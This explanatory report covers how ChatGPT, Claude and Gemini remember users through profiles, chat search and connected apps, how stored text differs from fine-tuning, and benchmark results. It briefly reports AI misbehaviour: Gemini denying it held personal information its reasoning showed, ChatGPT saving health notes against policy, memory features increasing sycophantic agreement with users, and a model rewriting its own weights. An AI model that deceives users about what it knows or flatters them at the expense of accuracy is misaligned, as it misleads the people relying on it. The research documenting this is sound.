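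Claude sends the tool a short query, such as "boiler losing pressure". Anthropic's software compares the query with her stored chats and copies the best matches into the context window. Claude reads them and replies that it was the valve. If the matches are about a different repair, Claude can try another query. The passages stay in that one chat, so if she asks again in a new chat next month, Claude has to search again. Anthropic calls this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a general name for having a model read retrieved text before it answers.

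Claude had two tools for searching past chats, which Willison (2025) confirmed in *Claude Memory* by asking Claude to list its tools with their descriptions. The conversation_search tool looks for a topic, while recent_chats fetches conversations in order of time and accepts "before" and "after" dates. The second tool is for requests that have no topic to search for, such as Khemani's example of asking what the user was working on at the start of November 2025.

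Kim's *Reverse Engineering Anthropic's Conversational Architecture* describes a topic search in Claude that asks for up to five results and returns excerpts of roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens or more. Kim inferred this from Claude's behaviour, so the figures may be inaccurate. Kim also believes that the tool matches text by meaning, while Khemani describes it as a search by keyword or topic. Anthropic calls it RAG, a term that covers both methods.

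By Kim's figures, a search that returns five excerpts of 2,000 tokens adds roughly 10,000 tokens, more than twice the length of ChatGPT's profile of Khemani. But the profile is added to every chat, so in the earlier example of 60 chats a month it used 240,000 tokens, as many as 24 searches. A person who asked about old conversations twice a week would use about a third of that. Claude's later profile, at 1,000 tokens, would add only as many tokens a month as six searches, so Anthropic could include it without giving up much of the saving.

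Searching the original chats also recovers what the assistant said. ChatGPT's list of recent conversations contained only the user's messages in May 2025, so it would have included the question about the boiler but not the diagnosis. If Claude's diagnosis was wrong, though, the search brings back the error too. Each search appears in the chat as a tool call, and Claude links to the conversations it cites, so users can see when this might be happening. Willison liked this design because he wanted to know what was going into the context window.

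At the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson distinguished the feature from ChatGPT's memory. According to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, he said it was not persistent memory, and that Claude would not build a profile of the user and would search past chats only when told to. Anthropic added profiles for Team customers exactly a month later, but individual subscribers had only search until late October.

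### ChatGPT's search tool

Rehberger found no sign of a search tool in ChatGPT when examining it for Embrace The Red in May 2025. The clearest date for the tool's arrival is 15 January 2026, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could "more reliably" find details from past chats if Plus and Pro users asked. OpenAI also said that any chat ChatGPT used would appear as a source they could open. "More reliably" could mean that a weaker search already existed, but OpenAI did not describe one.

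The next day, in a social media post, Tibor Blaho identified the tool behind the change as PersonalContextAgentTool, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users*. ChatGPT used it for questions that depended on the user's history, and it could search back to when the account was created.

In TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations*, the writer tested the search by asking ChatGPT what he had been asking it a year earlier. ChatGPT had previously answered such questions with suggestions like looking through the browser history. This time it showed a "remembering" message and gave a detailed account of his questions from that time, many of them about the films of Nicolas Winding Refn. Rehberger had failed three times with questions about conversations of about the same age. The TechRadar test shows that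 ChatGPT could now reach chats it couldn't reach eight months before, but one success doesn't establish how often the search works.

Khemani found that ChatGPT's tool returns summaries, whereas Claude's returns passages from the chats. A summary of the boiler conversation might say only that a leaking valve was to blame. That is shorter and answers the question, but it wouldn't much help a user who wanted the part number. A summary can also drop a word such as "considering", as happened with Khemani's trip to Turkey. The user can check by following the link to the original chat.

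OpenAI then widened what ChatGPT could search. From May 2026 it could draw on a Plus or Pro user's files and connected Gmail account as well as past chats. From August it could also search years of texts in Apple Messages on a Mac, if the user granted access. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reported that security experts worried most about the people who had sent those texts, since they had never agreed to have them searched. In October OpenAI added Apple's iCloud mail and calendar for users on every plan.

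### Gemini's route to personal data

Google was first to offer chat search. In February 2025 it let Gemini Advanced subscribers ask about something they had already discussed, or have Gemini summarise an old conversation. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, said Gemini would use information from "relevant chats" in its reply, which implies that some process selected them. A reply might indicate that Gemini had used past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Advanced can now recall and use your past chats* (2025).

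Subscribers had to ask Gemini to recall past chats. In August 2025, a feature called personal context let Gemini use details from past chats without being asked to recall them. In one of Google's examples, reproduced by 9to5Google, a user who has discussed the characters in a favourite comic book asks for a birthday party theme, and Gemini proposes a party based on one of those characters. The user doesn't mention the old conversation but does ask for a theme "unique to me", which is still a hint that personal information would help.

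Google has not explained whether Gemini's personal context feature searches old chats each time or works from stored notes. *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes Gemini as remembering "key details and preferences", which suggests stored notes. Khemani reports that Gemini records when it created and last updated each memory, and a search of raw chats would not need those records.

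One developer's experience supports the same conclusion. In *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, JakaJancar describes asking Gemini a basic programming question and getting a reply that mentioned a tool he had used before. Answering the question hardly required a search of old chats, so the detail was probably already in the context window. Gemini at first denied having the information, although its displayed reasoning suggested otherwise. This is a single case, and displayed reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model produced an answer.

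Personal Intelligence, announced in January 2026, let Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and the user's Google searches, choosing the sources itself and combining what it found. Gemini users could already type "@Gmail" to look up a flight, but they had to know which app held the answer.

The main obstacle was the amount of data. If a user's email and photos came to 100 times Gemini 3's context window, they would fill about 150,000 pages at Google's conversion rate, and the window could hold at most 1% of them at once. Context packing has to select and condense that small part.

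The choosing relies partly on dense retrieval, which searches by meaning. A separate model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. As a toy example with invented figures, let the first number stand for food and the second for household repairs. "I am vegetarian" might be (0.9, 0.1), a request for dinner ideas (0.8, 0.2), and a chat about a boiler (0.1, 0.9). To score a match, the system multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results:

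dinner ideas and "I am vegetarian": 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

dinner ideas and the boiler: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The remark about being vegetarian scores higher, so the search returns it first. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most have no simple label such as "food".

Venkatachary illustrates the process with a user who asks for a list of restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The request doesn't name the city, the hotel or the dates. Gemini first searches for the missing facts, including in recent emails, where it can find the hotel reservation and the flight's arrival time. It also looks up the user's past restaurant reservations and saved places to learn what they like. Photos, earlier Gemini chats, Google searches and YouTube history can supply more clues.

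The system then has to condense all this. A hotel's confirmation email may run to two pages, but Gemini needs only the address and dates. It might summarize twenty restaurant bookings in one line, noting that the user often eats Japanese food and usually books for two. With these details in its context window, Gemini recommends restaurants near the hotel that suit the user's habits. Google doesn't disclose how the condensing works or how much of it happens before the user asks.

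The restaurant request is harder than the boiler question because one search depends on another. Gemini has to identify the hotel before it can search for restaurants nearby, and it has to infer which old bookings reflect the user's taste. Venkatachary credits much of this ability to Gemini 3's better reasoning and tool use and to Google's earlier research on retrieval. A forecaster who has already accounted for Gemini 3's general improvement should therefore be careful about counting Personal Intelligence as a separate advance.

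### Where retrieval breaks

An answer from the archive depends on a chain of steps. Someone must have recorded the fact, the assistant must decide to search, the search must find the right passage, and the model must use it correctly. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(right answer) = P(recorded) × P(searches) × P(finds) × P(uses correctly)

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the overall chance of success is about 0.62, so the assistant fails more than a third of the time even though no single step fails more than a fifth of the time. If it always searched, the overall chance would rise to 0.77. Improving the other steps could not raise it above 0.9, because a tenth of the facts are not in the archive.

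The decision to search is easy to get wrong because many questions that would benefit from past chats don't mention them. An assistant that searches only on request might suggest beef stew to a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas. The need for speed makes the decision harder. Google separates general questions from personal ones so it can answer the general ones faster, while a personal question may bring up a "Personalizing" message as Gemini works. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced "Fast answers" for common questions that don't need a personal response, and these answers don't use past chats or memory. If either system treats a personal question as general, the user gets a quick answer that leaves out relevant personal information.

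Searching more readily can also make answers worse. *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, in Tom's Guide, describes switching the feature off because Gemini kept bringing personal details into answers where they didn't belong.

Search can also miss relevant chats because of where they are stored. According to Anthropic's August 2026 help page, Claude can search only one project at a time, or only the chats outside all projects. A consultant who settled a client's budget inside a project therefore won't find it by asking in an ordinary chat. Broad questions can also produce incomplete answers. If someone had 40 chats about work last month and the tool returns five excerpts, a summary of the month may read smoothly but leave out most of it. Google similarly warns that Gemini may have information on only a fraction of a month's activities. Users will find these omissions much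 harder to notice than a wrong answer to a specific question.

Searching past chats cannot find facts the user never mentioned. A search of Khemani's chats would find both Thailand and Turkey, but not which one he chose. He argues that even a perfect memory system with unlimited computing power could not learn a fact it never encountered. Connected apps reduce this problem, since a search of his email could find the bookings if he asked which trip he had taken. But he already knows where he went, so he has no reason to ask. The assistant would have to detect the conflict and look up the answer unprompted.

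### A standing profile plus search

Search and profiles each handle some cases that the other misses. A line in a profile helps with the dinner request, which gives the assistant no cue to search, while a search can find the boiler detail, which is too small for a profile. Khemani concluded in 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude had converged on using both. ChatGPT started with the profile and added search nine months later, while Claude started with search and added the profile one month later.

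ChatGPT and Claude still combine memories written in advance with a search for everything else. ChatGPT keeps its written memory as a single running profile, while Claude switched from one to individual entries in July 2026. As of August, Claude's memory was free, but its search was only for paying customers. Claude can also search some outside accounts. Anthropic offers a connector that lets it search and read Microsoft 365, including Outlook email.

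| Assistant | Memory written in advance | Search of past chats | Examples of other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Profile, from April 2025 | From January 2026 | Gmail, Apple Messages, uploaded files |
| Claude | Daily summary, from September 2025; entries, from July 2026 | From August 2025 | Microsoft 365 |
| Gemini | Key details and preferences, from August 2025 | From February 2025 | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Google searches |

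Gemini fits the pattern fairly well. If personal context relies on stored notes, Gemini had both parts by August 2025, before either rival. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini checks for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps would help. That is more selective than ChatGPT, which adds the profile to every chat, though the developer's programming question suggests that Gemini adds some details whether or not they help.

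Google's clearest advantage is that many Gemini users have kept their mail and photos with Google for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade users to connect an email account run by another company. But in November 2026 Personal Intelligence was still in beta and had not reached most of Europe. A user in Paris could have Gemini remember past chats but could not use Personal Intelligence to plan dinner around a hotel booking in Gmail.

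## Whether the model itself learns anything

Notes, profiles and search results all reach a model as text, but an assistant that has read the right text can look very much like one that has learned. In 2025, for example, Raphael Roche commented on Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that ChatGPT had seemed more intelligent as its memory filled up, probably because the memory added "a layer of user-specific fine-tuning". That memory was an editable file of notes, whereas fine-tuning would have required OpenAI to train a separate version of the model for him.

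There is no good evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did this for any individual user between 2024 and 2026. According to Venkatachary, Gemini puts users' personal data into the context window, and Claude's users can read and edit what Claude remembers. OpenAI explained much less when ChatGPT began to draw on past chats in April 2025, so people outside the company tried to infer the mechanism from ChatGPT's behaviour.

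### How to tell stored text from fine-tuning

Suppose a user mentions once that her tortoise is called Ottoline. If ChatGPT stores memories as text, it can give the exact name in a later chat when that remark is in its context window, and can only guess otherwise. Once she has deleted every copy of the remark, it should never do better than guessing.

Fine-tuning on her chats would shift the weights slightly towards the right answer. After a single mention, ChatGPT might only suggest an old-fashioned name beginning with O, or get the name right three times in ten. Deleting the chat wouldn't reverse the change to the weights.

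Experiments on training facts into weights support the prediction of blurred recall. Researchers at Georgia Tech did this with a method called Synapse, and Inc. Russia reports that the updated models were sometimes worse than a database search at recalling exact figures, such as the wind speed in an invented hurricane. Fine-tuned knowledge can also work in only one direction. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2025), an essay on personalised models, mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. Such a model might be able to name the tortoise but not say who Ottoline is, whereas a model with the sentence in its context window can usually answer both questions.

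The deletion test starts with removing the fact from saved memories, the memory summary, chats, files and connected apps, as OpenAI instructs. Deleting what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats may take up to 30 days. The user could then ask ChatGPT 100 times, in temporary chats, to pick her tortoise's name from a list of ten. Temporary chats don't create memories, so the questions wouldn't put the name back.

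Random guessing would get about 10 right, and very rarely more than 20. ChatGPT might tend to choose the name Ottoline anyway, so she should also ask the same questions from a stranger's account. If only her account scored 30, some information about the tortoise had survived deletion. A score of 10 would be less informative, because OpenAI could have discarded her personal version of the model and trained a new one without that chat.

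### Gwern's inference from all-or-nothing recall

Nobody in the LessWrong discussion reported running a deletion test. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has experimented with language models for years, relied on users' descriptions of ChatGPT's recall. On the day of the April release, he wasn't sure whether OpenAI was using only retrieval or also "lightweight finetuning". Some weeks later, he concluded that OpenAI was not fine-tuning the model for each user.

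Many people who had tested the feature by then reported that ChatGPT either knew something from another session or didn't, and it seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. Gwern expected that fine-tuning would instead produce fuzzy recall, with information from all recent sessions showing up in its answers, so he concluded that ChatGPT mostly relied on retrieval, together with a written summary of the user.

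The retrieval part conflicts with Rehberger's study, which found no search tool in May 2025. *How ChatGPT Memory Works* (2025), a post on a personal blog, agreed with Gwern because ChatGPT could quote messages from other conversations when given a description of them. But Rehberger's printout included the user's own messages from about 40 recent chats. If the quoted messages were among those, ChatGPT could have copied them without searching.

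Both explanations still count against fine-tuning. Users would see all-or-nothing recall in either case, because a search either returns a passage or misses it, and a list of 40 chats either includes a conversation or has dropped it. Rehberger's printout is the stronger evidence, since it shows the text that ChatGPT could have been using. If the system prompt contains the user's city, there's no need to suppose that the weights do too. The printout doesn't rule out additional fine-tuning with effects too small to notice.

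Gwern's later work makes his argument from all-or-nothing recall look weaker. In *Guardian Angels*, revised in June 2026, he argues that ordinary fine-tuning tends to store a fact along a single path from question to answer. The model can then recall the fact when a question is worded like the training text, but may fail to when the wording differs. A fine-tuned ChatGPT could therefore seem to know about the tortoise in one chat and not in the next. Fine-tuning less easily explains how ChatGPT could accurately quote a message that someone had typed only once.

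### The cost of a separate model for each user

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali had another reason for doubting that OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT for each user. Replying to Gwern, he argued that personal weights would tie each user to particular machines. Any idle machine can answer the next question when everyone shares the same weights, but a user with personal weights would have to wait for a machine that held them, even if others were free.

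Suppose each user asks six questions an hour and each answer takes ten seconds. A machine reserved for one user would work for only one minute an hour, and a thousand users would need a thousand machines. If they shared one model, about 17 machines could do the same 1,000 minutes of work each hour, with some spares for busy moments. In practice, a machine also answers many people at once, which is much easier when they all use the same weights.

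This is a strong argument against giving everyone a complete copy of the model, but a weaker one against low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares the memory an adapter needs to that of one short iPhone video. Ali thought that even an adapter would have to stay on the machine that trained it, but a company could copy a file of that size to any available machine.

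Adapters would still take far more space than profiles. At 100 megabytes each, a size chosen for illustration, adapters for 100 million users would take 10 petabytes. A 4,000-token profile takes about 16 kilobytes, so profiles for the same users would take 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

The training also costs money. Gwern estimates that a model that keeps learning as it works would cost more than three times as much to run as one with fixed weights, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as processing the text, and is done on top of it. He thinks designers of the personal assistant he proposes should plan for a price above $1,000 a month, at least 50 times what ChatGPT Plus cost in 2025. A company with hundreds of millions of users, most of them on free accounts, therefore has a reason to store memories as text instead.

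### How chats help train later models

Users' chats can affect the weights of later models, because the companies train those models on some of what people type. By default, OpenAI excludes content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces from training.

According to Venkatachary, Google's training data for Gemini can also include "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini used to help with a reply. By that description, an excerpt from an email could become training data if Gemini used it to answer a question, even though Google doesn't train on the inbox directly.

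If thousands of people correct ChatGPT on the same point of tax law, a later model may get it right even for someone who has never asked about tax. The name of one person's tortoise would be a single line in an enormous body of text. If a model did learn the name, it would be available in every account, so the stranger's account in the deletion test would score well too.

This kind of training doesn't depend on a memory feature, because the company can use the chats directly. It also happens after the conversation, which gives the company time to choose what the model learns from. As Transformer points out, a model that updated its weights after every piece of feedback would be easy for malicious users to corrupt, and well-meaning users could gradually make it forget its original training.

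### Why new learning can erase old learning

Researchers call that loss catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things, so changing a weight to fit a new fact can spoil an old one. A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show how:

output = (a × first input) + (b × second input)

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by the weights *a* and *b* and adds the results. Both weights start at 1. An old question has inputs 1 and 1, and the model correctly answers 2. A new question has inputs 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* unchanged, because *b* is multiplied by zero. The model now gets the new question right but answers 4 to the old one.

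Training on both questions together gives *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, which produce the right answer to both. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. It works here because two weights are enough to fit two questions. They might not fit a third, but a larger model would have spare weights.

Writers disagree about how serious the problem still is. Gwern considers it largely solved by large models and a little replay, which he thinks may add as little as 5% to the cost. Herd wrote in 2025 that newer methods had nearly eliminated it in fine-tuning. Transformer describes it as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the small networks where researchers first saw it over 35 years ago, and cites some evidence that larger models may forget more. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a solution. Transformer lists replay among the workarounds that companies already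 use, and a workaround that is good enough for an occasional update might fail over years of daily updates.

A model that forgets nothing may still use what it has just learned poorly. Gwern notes that fine-tuning a model on a document generally works less well than putting the document in its context window. He suggests training on paraphrases and on questions the model writes for itself, so that it can retrieve each fact in many ways.

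Synapse similarly uses one language model to write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about invented events set between 2030 and 2035, then trains another model on them. According to Inc. Russia, Google's open model Gemma 3 scored 79.07% on a test about those events after this training, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method. The gap was especially large on questions that required connecting several events. The researchers haven't yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

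### Titans, Nested Learning and models that edit themselves

Google's researchers have tried designing a model so that part of it can learn while in use. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger main model. The main model's weights stay fixed, but the memory network's weights change when the input is surprising. A remark that contradicts what the user said earlier would update the network, whereas one that repeats a familiar detail might change it very little.

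Nested Learning followed in November 2025. It arranges a model in layers that change at different speeds, with fast layers taking in new information at once and slow ones preserving older knowledge. A model built this way, HOPE, outperformed models of the standard design on several benchmarks.

The specialists Transformer quoted were cautious. Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, doubted that it was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than commercial models have, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. To meet Liu's higher standard, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve, without overwriting what it knew.

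In November 2026 researchers at six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had rewritten some of them directly, without ordinary training. The researchers gave the model its own weights, a workspace for testing changes and graded answers to practice maths problems. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best result was a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model hadn't seen. The model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions reported for that version of the experiment and withdrew from the other five. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

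The work has not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Continual learning would require gains to accumulate across sessions, but every session started again from the original weights.

### Products that retrain on use

By late 2026 companies could buy a limited form of learning in the weights. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had opened a platform that collects feedback on how an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) performs in a customer's software and automatically retrains the model on it. According to Inc. Russia, customers including Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation.

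Engram launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, according to Quartz (2026). It trains adapters on a team's documents and conversations so that users don't have to explain to the model how their team works. Its co-founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, described the approach in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Biderman would still leave some facts outside the weights, such as the number of a hotel room someone stayed in a year ago. He said that deciding what to train into the model and what to look up is an unsolved problem.

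Engram's main selling point is that its models use fewer tokens. Biderman said they could answer some questions with 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, tested Engram's models and reported a smaller reduction. Its co-founder Simon Last said in a press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online that the models used about a tenth as many tokens and came close to the quality of the leading models. Both statements come from businesses with a stake in the product, and neither concerns whether a model keeps improving over months of work. Engram's project with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

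Trajectory and Engram both train models for organisations, which have more data and money than a single subscriber. Both kinds of training also require access to a model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish for their leading models, so a ChatGPT user can't add Engram's training to her account. Lin said people in the field were still waiting for the first proof that they could teach a model over time, like an intern, and see it improve.

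## How well the memory features work

When OpenAI relaunched dreaming in June 2026, it published test scores for three generations of ChatGPT's memory, as available to Plus and Pro subscribers: saved memories (2024), saved memories with Dreaming V0 (2025), and Dreaming V3.

The first test measured factual recall, using requests that depended on something the user had told ChatGPT before, such as which camera they owned. The second measured how well ChatGPT followed preferences. OpenAI counts both instructions like "don't bring up Stan again" and unstated wishes, such as local suggestions for someone who lives near San Francisco, as preferences. The third used questions whose right answer changes over time. OpenAI presented the scores in charts, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* repeated the 2025 and 2026 scores, describing them as internal evaluations.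 In the table, the failure rate is 100% minus the score.

| Test | Score, 2024 | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Failures, 2024 | Failures, 2025 | Failures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 58.5% | 32.1% | 17.2% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% | 68.6% | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% | 90.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% |

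Judged by the scores, progress slowed. Recall rose by 26.4 percentage points in the first step and by 14.9 in the second. But a score can't go above 100%, so the gains have to shrink as it gets closer, and users notice failures more than points. Recall failures fell by almost the same factor each time:

2024 to 2025: 58.5 ÷ 32.1 = 1.82

2025 to 2026: 32.1 ÷ 17.2 = 1.87

Failures to stay current fell by a factor of about 1.9 in each step, while failures to follow preferences fell by factors of about 1.5 and 1.6. Two steps are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern held for one more step, recall failures would fall to about 9%.

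A failure rate of 17.2% is still high for a feature people rely on. If the test questions resemble ordinary use and the failures are independent, someone who needs ChatGPT to recall five facts in a week has about a 61% chance of at least one failure.

OpenAI hasn't published the questions or said how many there were, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The missing count probably matters less than the missing questions, because even with only 100 questions per test, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 12 points between two equally good systems, and the smallest gap in the table is 14.9 points.

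The choice of questions matters more, because OpenAI tested its new design against the goals it had set for that design. The largest improvement came in the test that the 2024 system was almost bound to fail because its notes were stale. OpenAI also writes that the model is "rewarded" for using the right context, and researchers normally use "rewarded" to describe training. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the 2026 system on similar questions, but if it did, the system's scores would overstate its performance in ordinary chats.

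OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of better memory from that of better models. ChatGPT's underlying models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and a stronger model could do more with the same notes. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could run the old and new memory systems with the same model. To use invented numbers, if the 2026 model scored 60% on recall with the 2024 notes and 83% with dreaming, dreaming would account for 23 points of the improvement since 2024, and the model for most of the remaining 18 or so. The real split could be very different.

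### Memories from 80 real accounts

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The users requested their records under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated them to the study. The records contained 2,050 notes written with the bio tool, across 65 accounts.

The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember" and "add to memory". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of the notes without being asked.

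Searching for words is a crude way to identify requests. A second study of donated records, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), used approximate matching. A loose setting counted "do you remember the news?" as a command, while a strict one missed commands with typing errors. The trigger words that Dash and colleagues give as examples are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Still, even if the search had found only one in three requests, ChatGPT would have started about 88% of the notes.

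The audit found that ChatGPT usually saved memories without an explicit request, which makes the feature look less passive than in OpenAI's later account, where saved memories relied on strong cues. But the audit counted only the notes ChatGPT wrote. The conversations contained 22,971 user messages, and the researchers didn't measure how many of the messages without a note contained something worth saving. ChatGPT could therefore have written most of its notes unasked and still have missed much of what OpenAI's recall test covered.

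According to the audit, 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, such as health and religion. About six in ten of those sensitive notes, or roughly 90, concerned health, which is about as many as all the requests the researchers detected. Unless nearly every request was about health, ChatGPT saved most of the health notes unprompted, despite OpenAI's policy of not doing so. The percentages are approximate because OpenAI's GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on these categories.

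Just over half of the notes described something psychological, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. A note like that could help ChatGPT give better advice, but if it were false or out of date, it could do more harm than a note that gave the wrong camera model.

Most of the notes reflected what people had written. The researchers reported that 84% were directly grounded in the user's words, but they judged this by how much of a note's wording appeared anywhere in the user's history, including earlier notes. In a long history, many words will match by accident. The figure was 47% when each note was compared with only the message that triggered it.

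In a more useful check, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. ChatGPT saved one weakly supported note, "User likes Nirvana", after someone asked for similar bands. Some low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o had no access to uploaded files, from which ChatGPT might have taken a name. At face value, the low ratings amount to about three doubtful notes per account, out of an average of 32.

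A faithful note can become false later, and the audit didn't check for that. It also covered only individual notes. Profiles condense many chats and can go wrong in other ways. Khemani's profile, for example, recorded holiday ideas for Thailand and Turkey as two trips.

### Google's list of faults

Google published no scores for Personal Intelligence, but Venkatachary lists the faults the company knew about at launch. The list is good evidence that these faults occur, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

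Google uses the term "tunnel vision" for cases where Gemini gives one true fact about a user too much weight. For example, Gemini plans a whole trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or recommends only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. Better recall would not help, since Gemini has already found the fact in both cases.

Gemini can also mix people up. If a user buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday, it may suggest more concerts to the user. It may mistake a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend. It may also get dates wrong, such as by treating an upcoming application deadline as past.

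Other faults arise because records are incomplete. Gemini may propose an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it. Google says the model often treats a record of a transaction as proof of a completed action. This makes email less reliable for correcting a profile, since a booking may be for a trip that the user later cancelled.

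Users can tell Gemini when it has made a mistake, but Google warns that Gemini sometimes overlooks the correction, especially when a later request is ambiguous.

### Recall tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have mostly tested language models directly, or memory systems from other developers, rather than the features built into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They need to control what goes into memory, which is hard in a consumer app. Their results show how difficult the task is, but can't confirm OpenAI's scores.

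LongMemEval, a widely used test from 2025, has a system read a long history of conversations and then answer questions about it. The system must find facts from one or several chats, reason about dates, account for updated information, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published scores ranging from 68% to 85%. OpenAI's 82.8% falls within that range but is based on different questions, so it is not directly comparable.

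*Convomem Benchmark* (2025) argues that LongMemEval's 500 questions, split among several categories, leave too few in each. With 100 in a category, a score of 80% could easily be 8 points too high or too low, which is about half the range of the published scores.

Later tests are harder. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) extends the history to 10 million tokens, ten times the size of Gemini 3's context window, and tests more abilities, such as putting events in order and resolving contradictions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and six separate memory systems on histories in which facts keep changing. A correct answer has to combine information from several chats and avoid facts that are no longer true, so a system that keeps every fact, including the user's old address, would do badly.

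A model can also know a user's preference without acting on it, so *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether the model knows each preference and whether the preference affects a reply. To measure the effect, it compares the reply with one from the same model without memory, a kind of control that OpenAI's comparison lacks.

### When memory makes answers worse

OpenAI's three tests reward ChatGPT for using what it remembers but don't appear to penalise it for using memories when none are relevant. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this mistake and finds that memory systems often retrieve notes unrelated to the question, and that models then give those notes too much attention. That would make Google's coffee-shop holiday a fault in both retrieval and attention.

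Memory can also increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without information about each student, and had another model judge whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

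Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4's 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini's 16%. GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no significant change. For Llama 4 Scout, the students' full conversations increased agreement by 25%, but profiles had no significant effect. So the risk depends on both the model and how the system stores the memory.

A model that passes one test for sycophancy may still fail another. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with right answers, using generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. It compared a model's answers with no history, with the full conversation, and with notes from one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. It measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without history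 but answered wrongly, in agreement with the user, once it had the history or notes. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Accuracy, science | Accuracy, moral questions | Sycophancy, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
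| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

The moral questions had two options, so accuracy with Mem0 was only a little better than guessing. Science answers changed much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar weakness on moral questions. Its sycophancy rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

The notes led to more sycophancy than the conversations they came from, which Bensal and colleagues attribute mainly to what the memory systems leave out. Suppose a user insists that antibiotics will cure the flu, and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses. A system that stores only "User takes antibiotics for flu" keeps the mistake without the correction. With Mem0, sycophancy was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user or argued back. But when the user admitted the error, sycophancy on moral questions fell to 6.9%.

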